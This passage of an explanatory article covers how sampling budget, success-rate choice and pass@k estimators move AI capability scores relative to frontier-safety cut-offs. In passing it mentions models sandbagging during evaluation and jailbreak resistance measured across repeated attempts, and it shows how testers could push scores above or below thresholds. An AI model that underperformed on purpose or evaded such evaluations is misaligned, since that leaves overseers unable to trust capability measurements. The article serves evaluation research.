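# How sampling budget and estimator choice affect capability scores used as safety thresholds

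## What a capability score is and how a safety threshold uses it

Companies that build large AI models test them for abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or making a biological weapon. Many of these tests produce a score, which the company compares with a cut-off it chose beforehand. A score above the cut-off can lead the company to add safeguards, limit who may use the model, or hold the model back from release. The score depends on what the model can do, but also on how many attempts the testers gave it, how long each attempt could run, how they marked the answers and which average they used. Two competent teams can therefore test the same model and get scores on opposite sides of the cut-off.

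The safety policies that attach consequences to these scores are recent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the policies that twelve companies published after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. It describes a sound policy as one built on an if-then rule. If a measured indicator of risk reaches a set level, the company's protections must reach a matching level, and if the company cannot build those protections, it pauses. Governments have begun to rely on these policies. A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires it to give the regulator such a policy. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own policy, though nobody has settled what counts as a violation.

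### From a task to a score

A *task* is one problem in an evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, includes an evaluation with 108 tasks about laboratory work. Each task describes a common published procedure with a gross error in it, along with the failed result, and the model must explain in a short answer how to fix the procedure. Tasks in hacking evaluations take longer. The model works as an agent, running commands, reading the output and deciding what to try next until it breaks into the target or reaches a limit.

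One attempt at one task is a *run* (other writers say sample, rollout, trial or trajectory). Runs differ even when the model and the task stay the same. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A single different token early on can lead an agent to open a different file or try a different approach, so the same model may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next.

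Although results scatter, the *per-run success probability*, or *p*, is fixed. It is the chance that one run solves a given task under a given setup. Testers can't observe *p* directly, so they run the task *n* times and divide the number of successes by *n*. This is the simplest example of an *estimator*, a formula that turns observed runs into an estimate of something unknown. Three successes in ten runs give an estimate of 0.3, but a task with a true *p* of 0.2 also yields exactly three successes in ten about a fifth of the time, and one with a *p* of 0.5 does so about an eighth of the time.

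The *grader* decides whether an attempt counts as a success, and may be a test program, another language model or a person. A program can check, for example, whether an attacker's code ran on the target machine. Grading written answers about laboratory procedures takes judgement, and graders that rely on judgement make more mistakes.

The last step is to average the results. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 41.36% on the 108 laboratory questions. That figure matches 134 correct answers out of 324 but no whole number out of 108, so the score is probably an average over three runs of each question. The cut-off was 54%, the 80th percentile score among 19 scientists to whom OpenAI had given the same test, all with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Astra scored below the cut-off, but OpenAI still treated it as highly capable in biology because its results on three other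 tests exceeded their cut-offs once OpenAI had adjusted for refusals.

### From words to a cut-off

That outcome makes sense only if the cut-off on a test and the level of danger that matters are separate things. The level of danger is the *capability threshold*, and companies usually describe it in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. The aim is to prevent what OpenAI calls severe harm: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A High model could widen routes to such harm that already exist, in the plain wording of OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and a Critical one could open routes without precedent. In cybersecurity the two levels look like this:

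| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find unknown flaws and build working attacks of every severity across many hardened critical systems with no human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Safeguards during development as well, whatever the release plans; a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would suffice |

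No test measures these descriptions directly. For biology, the High threshold concerns whether a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI cannot test this by giving novices a pathogen, so it relies on indirect evidence. It assumes that a main obstacle for novices is hands-on laboratory skill, especially the ability to work out why an experiment failed. It therefore tests the model on troubleshooting questions and uses the performance of good human experts as the mark. This mark is an *indicative threshold*, a level of performance on one evaluation that OpenAI has fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold.

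Every step in that reasoning can fail. A model might answer troubleshooting questions better than most virologists and still be little help to a beginner in the lab, or the real obstacle might be obtaining materials. The cut-offs are also based on small groups. On a set of virology questions, 36 experts averaged 22.1% and the 78th percentile was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% and used as its estimate of the 80th percentile. There is even less evidence behind the cut-offs for the Critical level in biology. OpenAI acknowledges that these are difficult to set, and it based several provisional ones on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

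Other organisations work similarly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes defining the capability levels at which misuse could occur and then mapping each to a measurable score. The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template policy from METR, which evaluates advanced models, describes simple benchmarks as only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities and sets its cut-offs low to allow for that.

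Because the proxy is loose, a score above an indicative threshold does not by itself establish that a model has crossed the capability threshold. Under the OpenAI policy, staff compile the automated results in a report, note anything that should affect their interpretation, and send it to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence such as expert attacks or laboratory studies. It weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

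This discretion lets experts discount a bad test, but it also makes the policy hard for outsiders to check. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve companies on how well they had defined the amount of risk they would accept, and all scored below 25%. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a policy revision that would bring together safeguards across training and deployment. By November, the company required a safety review before a model could move from sandboxed research to employee use, and another before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

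### Ruling a level in or out

A *rule-in* is a developer's conclusion that a model has reached a capability threshold, and a *rule-out* is the conclusion that the model is below it. Often the evidence supports neither, and the developer's next step then depends on which conclusion its policy requires before it may continue as usual.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. This failed rule-out was enough for OpenAI to tighten its security and pause any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the rule-in more than three weeks later.

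A rule-out is important in these policies because it permits a company to do nothing further. Shah and colleagues call the corresponding argument an inability safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. An inability safety case argues this on the grounds that the model cannot cause the harm.

A developer can miss a dangerous capability and release a model without the protections it needs, or trigger safeguards for a model that never posed the danger. OpenAI wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, so high recall means few misses. Precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous, so high precision means few false alarms. For a given test, lowering the cut-off reduces misses but increases false alarms.

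A miss can do more harm than a false alarm. At worst, a miss could contribute to harm on the scale that the policy exists to prevent, and a company cannot recall a model once it has published the weights. A false alarm wastes time and money and makes the model less useful. The Astra case shows how large these burdens can be, although OpenAI judged the trigger there to be warranted. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release. In August, it reported an estimate that monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the model use being monitored. It also expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity use to a small group of testers. A false alarm that imposed the same burdens would deprive defenders of a useful tool without making anyone safer.

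### Why developers call a score a lower bound

Testers try to bring out the model's full capability, a process called *elicitation*. OpenAI aims to use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and keep track of long tasks. Even then, the company treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the capability people may later draw from the model.

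Testing has to stop at some point, but users can keep experimenting for as long as they have the model. One of them may write a better scaffold, train the model further on a narrow skill, or let it work for longer. Shah and colleagues point out that a bad actor may also put in much more effort than the developer's staff did. A model might also underperform on purpose during testing, which researchers call sandbagging.

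This supports ruling a capability level in much better than ruling it out. A model that took over a hardened browser during testing can do so, but one that failed might have succeeded with a better setup. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from a project that rates developers' safety practices, objects that evaluations give a lower bound when the point of running them is to find an upper one. The objection is logically correct, so a developer that wants to rule a level out has to add something to the score, such as a margin below the cut-off or an argument about how far better elicitation could raise the result. On some biology tests, OpenAI counts every refusal as a success and calls the result a conservative upper bound. This adjusts only for refusals, not for a better scaffold or a longer run.

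A score can be too high because of luck, a lenient grader, or the model remembering the test material, so it is not a lower bound in the strict mathematical sense. On one hacking task, OpenAI found that Astra failed to exploit the flaw described in the task, then recalled a different, published flaw and used it to take control of the program. OpenAI suspects that familiarity with old flaws inflated the whole result.

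### Four choices that move the score

Elicitation can change what the model achieves. Testers also make four choices that can change a score substantially even when the model stays the same.

Testers choose which success rate to report. *Pass@1* is the average per-run success probability across tasks. *Pass@k* is the average chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and *all-k success* is the average chance that all *k* do. The choice of *k* depends on what the score is meant to measure, and *k* need not equal *n*, the number of runs the testers made.

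Evaluators choose the number of runs. More runs give a more precise estimate of *p*, and if a score counts the best of several attempts, extra attempts can raise the score but not lower it. On ExploitBench, a test of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine V8, OpenAI made five attempts at each flaw and gave full credit if the model ran code of its choice in any of them.

Evaluators choose how much compute each run may use. For a language model, this limit is largely a *token budget*, the most text the model may read and write in one run. A run that hits the limit one step short of a solution counts as a failure, just like a run that made no progress.

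Developers also choose the grader and its rules. In a 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge, OpenAI set the cut-off at 80% (48 questions). Astra scored 63.33% (38 questions). When OpenAI counted refusals and cautious partial answers as successes, Astra's score rose to 90% (54 questions), above the cut-off.

Using a hypothetical evaluation with 40 tasks, we can calculate the effect of each choice exactly. The model's probability of success on a single run is 0.9 for ten tasks, 0.3 for another ten, 0.05 for another ten and 0 for the remaining ten. The indicative threshold is 50%.

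## Choosing which success rate to report

Suppose a tester knows the hypothetical model's exact chance of solving each of the 40 tasks in a single run. The tester could still truthfully report a score of 8.7%, 74.9%, or several values in between, depending on which success rate they chose. That choice alone determines whether the model scores above or below the indicative threshold of 50%. The right rate depends on what would stop someone trying to do harm with the model: running out of attempts, getting caught, or running out of money.

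### The rates and their formulas

If a task has a per-run success probability of *p*, its pass@1 is *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Pass@k is the average of this probability over all the tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) used pass@k on 164 short programming problems, counting code as correct if it passed a set of tests. On three example problems in the paper, the model's chances of success in one attempt were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, so the wide spread in the hypothetical evaluation is realistic.

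All-k success is the average of *p*ᵏ. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for customer-service agents, which have to get the same request right every time. On its retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single trials, but its all-8 success was about 25%.

In a majority vote, the user asks the same question *k* times and acts on the most common answer. If each run gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer, and *k* is odd, the vote is right when more than half of the runs are right. The chance of exactly *j* right answers is C(*k*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ʲ, where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* runs out of *k*. Summing this over every *j* above *k*/2 gives the chance that the vote is right.

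Expected cost per success is an amount of money rather than a percentage. An attacker needs 1/*p* runs on average to get one success, so if each run costs *c*, the expected cost is *c*/*p*.

The four percentages come out as follows in the hypothetical evaluation. The vote uses nine runs to avoid ties.

| Per-run success probability (ten tasks each) | All 10 runs succeed | Majority of 9 runs | One run succeeds | At least 1 of 10 | At least 1 of 100 |
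|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 9.9% | 30.0% | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score (average of the 40 tasks) | 8.7% | 27.4% | 31.3% | 59.3% | 74.9% |

Pass@k crosses the threshold between four attempts (48.6%) and five (51.5%). It can never exceed 75%, because the model cannot solve ten of the tasks. All-k success falls towards zero as *k* grows, because the model has some chance of failing each task.

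More votes lower this model's score. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, explains that repetition favours whichever answer is already more likely, so voting helps on a two-answer question only when *p* is above one half. Here, voting makes the model almost always right on questions where *p* is 0.9 but almost always wrong where it is 0.3, and with enough votes the score settles at 25%. Voting can work better on questions with many possible wrong answers. If no single wrong answer is as common as the right one, a correct answer that appears in 30% of runs can still win, and the score would climb towards 50% or more.

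You can't work out any of these rates from pass@1 alone. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an average pass rate hides how success probabilities vary across tasks. A second model with the same 0.3125 chance of success on all 40 tasks would also have a pass@1 of 31.3%, but its pass@10 would be 97.6% instead of 59.3%, and its all-10 success would be practically zero. Variation across tasks also explains the GPT-4o result. A 61% chance on every task would have given an all-8 success of about 2%, so the reported 25% must come from a group of tasks that the model solved almost every time.

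### Matching the rate to the threat

Pass@k suits an attacker who can fail repeatedly with little consequence. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, describes the conditions that allow this: the attacker can go after many systems at once, a failed attempt often leaves the target unchanged and the way in still open, and defenders have trouble telling real attacks from harmless traffic. *k* should then be the number of attempts the attacker could plausibly make, which may be far more than the testers made.

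Testers may also have to change the model's settings. A higher temperature, for example, makes the model pick less likely tokens more often, so its attempts vary more. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100. Measuring *p* at the best temperature for a single attempt may therefore understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

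Other attackers need to succeed on the first attempt. If a state-backed group fails to enter a well-guarded system, it may alert the defenders, lose that route for good or cause a political incident. Pass@1 is the right rate if any failure ends the operation. In many other cases, a failure only sometimes ends it. Suppose that each failure leads to discovery with probability *d*, and that discovery ends the campaign. An attacker who otherwise keeps trying succeeds with probability *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). This equals *p* when *d* is 1, and it equals 1 when *d* is 0 for any task that the model can solve at all. In the hypothetical evaluation, the average is 53.6% with a one-in-ten chance of discovery after each failure and 46.7% with a one-in-five chance, so a fairly modest difference in how well the defenders keep watch moves the result across the threshold.

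All-*k* success suits an operation in which the model must succeed at every step. If ten independent steps each succeed 90% of the time, all ten succeed only about 35% of the time. The rate is an approximation because it is based on *k* repeats of the same task, while a real operation combines different tasks and depends most on its weakest step.

OpenAI has given similar reasons for its choices. In the safety report for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, it used pass@1, averaged over three runs, on a test of breaking into web applications. It wanted to measure consistency because a consistent model finds flaws more cheaply and may evade systems that look for large-scale repeated attacks. For a biology test of predicting which proteins bind to a target, it justified a fairly high cut-off of 30% by arguing that experiments are costly and errors compound from step to step, so a single unreliable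 step can make a project fail.

Yet OpenAI compared that 30% with a pass@4 score, which counts a task as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds. The mismatch did not change the conclusion, because Sol scored 7.6% and pass@4 can never be lower than pass@1. A generous rate makes it more convincing to rule a capability out but less convincing to rule one in, since a model could cross the cut-off on pass@4 and still be too unreliable for the project the cut-off was meant for.

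The same arithmetic applies to defences. OpenAI also tests how well Astra resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse. It counts the defence as successful only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. This is all-n success for the defender, which equals one minus the attacker's pass@n. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would resist all 100 out of 100 only 37% of the time.

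### Independent attempts

The formula for pass@k multiplies the chances of failure together, which is valid only if the attempts are independent. Testers can ensure this by starting every run from the same clean state. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how software can break this condition by counting the separate checks on one piece of code as separate attempts. Code that passes four of ten checks then gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, even though the agent made only one attempt and it failed.

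The target does not reset between an attacker's attempts. Some targets may be vulnerable to a certain attack and others not, however often the attacker retries. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts because half of the targets yield 10% of the time and the other half never do, then 100 attempts at a randomly chosen target have about a 50% chance of at least one success, not the 99.4% in the table. Defenders may also respond to early failures, and both effects make pass@k too high. But an attacker can study what went wrong and give the model better instructions, which makes later attempts more likely to work and pass@k too low.

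### Recognising the success

Somebody also has to pick out the attempt that worked. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as choosing the best of *k* samples with the help of an oracle that already knows the tests. A version of their model solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among them, but only 44.5% when it had to submit the sample with the highest average probability per token. Most of the gain from repeated sampling disappeared without a reliable way to tell good code from bad.

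Later work has found the same gap. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) compared the share of problems with at least one correct sample against three ways of choosing an answer automatically, including majority voting. The automatic methods stopped improving at around 100 samples, while the share with a correct sample kept rising past 95%. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) drew 16 answers to each problem. Of 186 problems that the model got wrong when it always took the most likely next token, 79% had a correct answer among the 16. But one selection method closed only 29% of the gap between majority voting and perfect selection on one set of problems, and 13% on another.

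If an attacker's check sometimes approves failed attempts, making more attempts can raise the chance of success only up to a limit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that an imperfect check does little harm when there are few attempts, but that wrong approvals limit success when there are many. Suppose the check approves every correct attempt and a share *f* of the incorrect ones, and the attacker commits to the first attempt that passes. With unlimited attempts, the chance of success is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*), which is the discovery formula with *f* in place of *d*. If the check wrongly approves one failure in five, the hypothetical model's chance of success cannot exceed 46.7%. Running the check again on the same attempts may not help, because it is liable to repeat its mistakes.

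Hacking tasks often have a nearly perfect test of success. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the testers hide a secret string, the flag, on the target system, and a model that produces the string has almost certainly broken in. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges built around the kinds of software OpenAI's own systems use, verifies success this way. A real attacker gets a comparable signal without extra work, because a command either runs on the victim's machine or does not. For tasks like these, pass@k with a large *k* describes something an attacker could do.

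Some tests define success more strictly than an attacker would. In ExploitGym, another OpenAI test, the model must retrieve the flag and an AI judge must confirm that it used the intended flaw. That is sensible for measuring a particular skill, but an attacker would accept any flaw that worked.

A laboratory protocol has no flag to confirm that an answer is right, so a novice who asks ten times how to rescue a failed experiment may get ten different answers and not know which to trust. The novice can only find out by running the experiment, which takes materials and time, and a bad result may come from their own handling rather than from the advice. The relevant *k* is therefore the number of experiments the novice could carry out and interpret, rather than the number of questions they could ask. Pass@1 or a majority vote comes closer to what the novice would experience. A pass@100 score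 on troubleshooting questions would describe a novice who has an expert on hand to pick out the right answer, and who therefore needs the model much less.

The distinction does not map neatly onto hacking and biology. A hacker trying to avoid detection may not learn that defenders have noticed until it is too late. In biology, OpenAI used to score a model's DNA designs with prediction software, which gives instant results. It has retired the test, partly because a good score from the software does not establish that a design would work in a real experiment.

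### Astra and Sol under different rates

In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported two success rates for the same runs on CyScenarioBench. This benchmark is a set of long hacking scenarios in which the model must plan an operation, carry it through several stages and recover from setbacks.

| Model | Average success rate | Scenarios solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 9 of 10 |
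| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 6 of 10 |

Astra would have crossed a 50% cut-off on either rate, while Sol would have crossed it on the count of scenarios solved but fallen well below it on the average. Irregular did not set such a cut-off. The count is a kind of pass@k, but Irregular does not give the number of runs behind it. The September figures should also be kept separate from those in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which reported in July that Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios and averaged 28% on an earlier version of the benchmark.

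In Irregular's shorter exercises, Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once. It succeeded every time in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, so the two it never solved must have been in the remaining category, evading detection. There it averaged 52%, against 51% for Sol. The newer model helps an attacker a good deal if they can retry freely but, as far as these exercises can show, much less if they have to stay hidden.

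SRE-Bench gives a cleaner comparison because the number of attempts is public. In each of its 262 tasks, a model must work out what a program does without seeing the source code, and the task counts as solved only if the model meets all six objectives. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol scored 55.9% and 68.7%, so a cut-off of 60% would have fallen between its two scores.

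The two models also fail in different ways. If Sol had had a 55.9% chance of solving every task, it would have solved about 96% of them within four attempts. It solved 68.7%, so most of its failures were on tasks that it seldom or never gets right. Astra solved nearly all of the tasks it had first failed when it tried again. The single-attempt scores show that Astra was better, but they don't show this difference. A developer can calculate both rates by running each task repeatedly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, defines pass@k and all-k success on the same 20 runs of each of its 507 tasks.

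### Expected cost per success

For an attacker with a limited budget, the obstacle is the total cost of repeated attempts. Irregular argues that a low success rate can be falsely reassuring, citing two of its own tests. In a challenge about a misused encryption scheme, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or about $224 per success. In the other, which required moving between machines on a network and exploiting a recently disclosed flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or about $965 per success. Irregular concludes that testers should treat a challenge as practically solved when the cost is this manageable.

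Failed runs account for most of the cost. Successful runs cost only $2.87 and $7.15 on average, because the model stops once it reaches the goal, while many failures continue to the limit. A report that quoted only the cost of a successful run would make the second attack look about 135 times cheaper than it is. The figures are also rough. One success in 24 runs would give the 4.16% rate, so the $965 figure may rest on a single lucky run. The next section covers how to estimate such rates from limited data.

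Even if the average cost of a success were known exactly, an attacker would have to budget more than that to be confident of succeeding. At a 1.7% success rate, $224 buys about 59 runs, and there is a 36% chance that all of them fail. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 175 runs, or roughly $670.

Averaging across tasks can also hide large differences in the cost of a success. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El et al., 2025) calculates the cost separately for each problem and treats it as infinite when the model cannot solve the problem. Irregular's formula divides the total cost of all runs by the number of successes, which gives the same result for a single task but not for a mixed set. If every run in the hypothetical evaluation cost $4, a success would cost $4.44 on the easiest tasks, $13.33 on the next group and $80 on the group after that, and the model could not solve the last ten tasks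 at any cost. Pooling all the runs gives $12.80 per success, which hides both the $80 tasks and the unsolvable ones. For a task that the model never solved, Irregular recommends reporting how much the testers spent before they stopped, since failure after spending $10,000 is much stronger evidence that the model cannot solve the task than failure after spending $2.

Prices also change. Erol and colleagues found that between May 2024 and February 2025 the lowest expected cost of a correct answer to complex quantitative problems halved every few months. Irregular suggests repeating the tests regularly, or publishing token counts so that readers can apply current prices. Token prices also affect comparisons between models. In the Astra safety report, OpenAI cites Irregular's estimate that a success with Astra cost about a third as much as one with Sol, but the estimate assumes that both models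 have the same price per token. If Astra's tokens cost three times as much as Sol's, a success would cost about the same with either model. The limit on each run also affects the cost of a success, because a longer run costs more but may succeed more often.

A skilled group may invest in better tools and pay less per attempt than the testers did, while an amateur who cannot reproduce the testers' setup will pay more per success. Irregular proposes building a safety margin into any cut-off expressed in money. The right margin would be hard to determine because the groups that matter most do not publish their costs.

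Money also stops being the main constraint when attackers risk detection. Live systems often have active defences and monitoring that test systems lack. These can lower the success rate, raise the price of each attempt, and end the campaign. With a 1.7% success rate and a one-in-ten chance of discovery after each failure, an attacker would succeed before being discovered only about 15% of the time, even with an unlimited budget.

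## Computing pass@k and its uncertainty from a limited number of runs

The scores in the last section came from known success probabilities. In practice, testers have only counts, such as three successes in ten runs, and they use one of two formulas to estimate pass@k from them. For three successes in ten runs, the first formula gives a pass@5 of 0.917 and the second gives 0.832. In the hypothetical evaluation, with ten runs per task, the first formula averages 51.5%, which is the true pass@5. The second averages 48.7%, which is below the 50% threshold.

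### Counting groups of runs

Suppose a tester has made *n* runs of one task and *c* of them succeeded. Imagine drawing *k* of those runs at random. There are C(*n*, *k*) possible groups, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of them contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The standard estimate of pass@k for a task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success. The score is the average of this estimate over all tasks. For example, ten runs can form 252 different groups of five. If three of the ten runs succeeded, 21 of those groups contain no success, so the pass@5 estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917.

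The estimator is *unbiased*, meaning that its estimates would average out to the true value if the tester repeated the whole evaluation many times. Any five of the ten runs, chosen before looking at the results, are independent attempts, so they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁵. This holds for each of the 252 groups of five, so the expected share of all-failure groups is also (1 − *p*)⁵. The overlap between groups affects how much the estimate scatters but not its average.

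Chen and colleagues introduced this estimator in their 2021 paper on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Earlier researchers had generated exactly *k* programs per problem and counted the problems with at least one correct program. That method is also unbiased, but its results vary a lot between repetitions. Chen and colleagues instead generated 200 programs per problem and used them all to estimate pass@k for every *k* up to 100.

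With numbers that large, the formula is awkward to compute directly, since C(200, 100) has 59 digits. Cancelling the common factors leaves a product with one factor for each success:

1 − (1 − *k*/(*n* − *c* + 1)) × (1 − *k*/(*n* − *c* + 2)) × … × (1 − *k*/*n*)

For three successes in ten runs and *k* = 5, the product is 3/8 × 4/9 × 1/2 = 1/12, so the estimate is again 1 − 1/12 ≈ 0.917. If there are fewer than *k* failures, every group of *k* runs contains a success, one factor becomes zero and the estimate is 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds logarithms instead of multiplying. The result is the same, but the programmer has to handle the case with a zero factor separately, because zero has no logarithm.

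All-*k* success has a matching estimator, C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of groups in which every run succeeded.

### Why the simpler formula comes out low

The *plug-in* estimator replaces *p* with *c*/*n* in the formula from the last section, which gives 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)ᵏ. This estimate is too low on average. For example, if a task has a *p* of 0.1 and we estimate pass@5 from five runs, the true value is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.410.

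| Successes in five runs | Chance of this result | Standard estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 32.8% | 1 | 0.672 |
| 2 | 7.3% | 1 | 0.922 |
| 3 or more | 0.9% | 1 | about 0.99 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 0.410 | 0.296 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to drawing with replacement. The plug-in formula gives the chance of at least one success in *k* draws from the *n* runs when each run is put back before the next draw. The same failed run can then come up twice, taking the place of a fresh attempt that might have succeeded.

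The shortfall shrinks as the number of runs grows, so a developer who used the plug-in formula could lower a model's score by testing it less. In the hypothetical evaluation, the plug-in estimate of pass@5 for the same model averages 46.1% with five runs per task and 48.7% with ten. Chen and colleagues found that the shortfall had not fully disappeared even when *n* was more than five times *k*.

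For all-*k* success, the plug-in formula (*c*/*n*)ᵏ errs in the other direction, giving estimates that are too high on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* attributes this to the shape of the curve, because the average of a fluctuating estimate's *k*th power is higher than the *k*th power of its average. With nine successes in ten runs, the plug-in formula gives an all-5 success of 0.590, while the standard formula gives 0.5. The plug-in formula therefore makes a model look safer than it is both when all-*k* measures resistance to jailbreaks and when pass@*k* measures a dangerous capability.

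However, bias measures an estimator's average error over many repetitions, and a tester usually has only one dataset. Three successes in ten runs could come from a task with a *p* of 0.3, where the true pass@5 is 0.832 and the plug-in estimate is exactly right. If *p* is 0.4, the true value is 0.922 and the standard estimate is much closer. The standard estimate is the closer of the two whenever *p* is above about 0.34, but the tester cannot determine from the ten results whether *p* is above that value.

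On a single task, the plug-in estimate may be more accurate than the standard one. In the five-run example, its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 0.38, against 0.49 for the standard estimate, which can only be 0 or 1. The standard estimator's advantage comes from averaging over tasks. Over 40 such tasks, the random errors largely cancel, and the typical error of the standard score falls to 0.08. The typical error of the plug-in score falls only to 0.13, because its bias is in the same direction on every task and doesn't cancel. For tasks like these, the standard estimator is more accurate when the score averages nine or more tasks.

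### Mistakes that the formula does not prevent

Pooling the runs of all the tasks before applying the estimator can greatly overstate pass@k. Ten runs of each of the 40 hypothetical tasks yield about 125 successes in 400. Putting that rate of 31.25% into the plug-in formula with *k* = 10 gives 97.6%, and applying the standard formula to the pooled counts gives 97.8%, but the true pass@10 is 59.3%. The pooled figures are too high because a group of ten runs drawn from all 400 nearly always includes a run at an easy task, and a success there doesn't count toward solving a hard one. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes the correct order, which is to estimate pass@k for each task and then average the estimates.

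Testers can also distort the score by stopping at the first success, which is tempting when runs are expensive. Suppose a tester tries each task up to ten times, stops as soon as the model solves it, and divides successes by runs. A task that the model solves on its first try scores 100%, because the tester never sees the failures that might have followed. For a task with a *p* of 0.3, the recorded rate averages 0.51. Across the hypothetical evaluation, the estimate of pass@1 averages 39.8%, when the true value is 31.3%.

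Such records are still useful. Whether the model solved a task within its first *k* runs is an unbiased, if noisy, estimate of pass@k for any *k* up to the limit. If the tester continues until the first success, the total cost of the runs, including the successful one, is an unbiased estimate of the expected cost per success. Only the estimate of the success rate is biased, which the tester can avoid by fixing the number of runs in advance.

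Reporting the best of several batches is harder to detect from outside. A batch of one run at each of the 40 tasks scores 31.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points. A tester who runs five batches and reports the highest score will publish about 37% on average, or about 40% with twenty batches. Neither figure estimates pass@1 or pass@k. A developer hoping to stay under a cut-off could just as easily report the lowest score.

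A milder version of this happens in honest elicitation when testers try several settings and keep the best. Chen and colleagues reported the best result from three sampling temperatures for GPT-Neo, an open model they used for comparison. Part of the best setting's lead is probably luck, so a careful tester picks the setting on one set of runs and computes the score on fresh ones.

The last mistake, mentioned earlier, is counting the checks on one attempt as separate attempts. Jiang and colleagues point out that this also makes the score depend on the size of the test suite: code passing two checks out of five gets a higher pass@5 than code passing four out of ten. They also simulated three coding agents making eight runs at each of ten tasks. Counting checks as attempts gave scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while counting complete runs gave 0 to 0.125. The size of that gap depends on the simulation,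 which treated a run as successful only if it passed at least 95% of its checks. There was also a gap in a small trial with a real agent, whose code passed 80% of the hidden checks on average across five software repairs but completed only one repair. The same error could occur in a hacking evaluation that records several milestones on the way to a break-in.

### How far one score can stray

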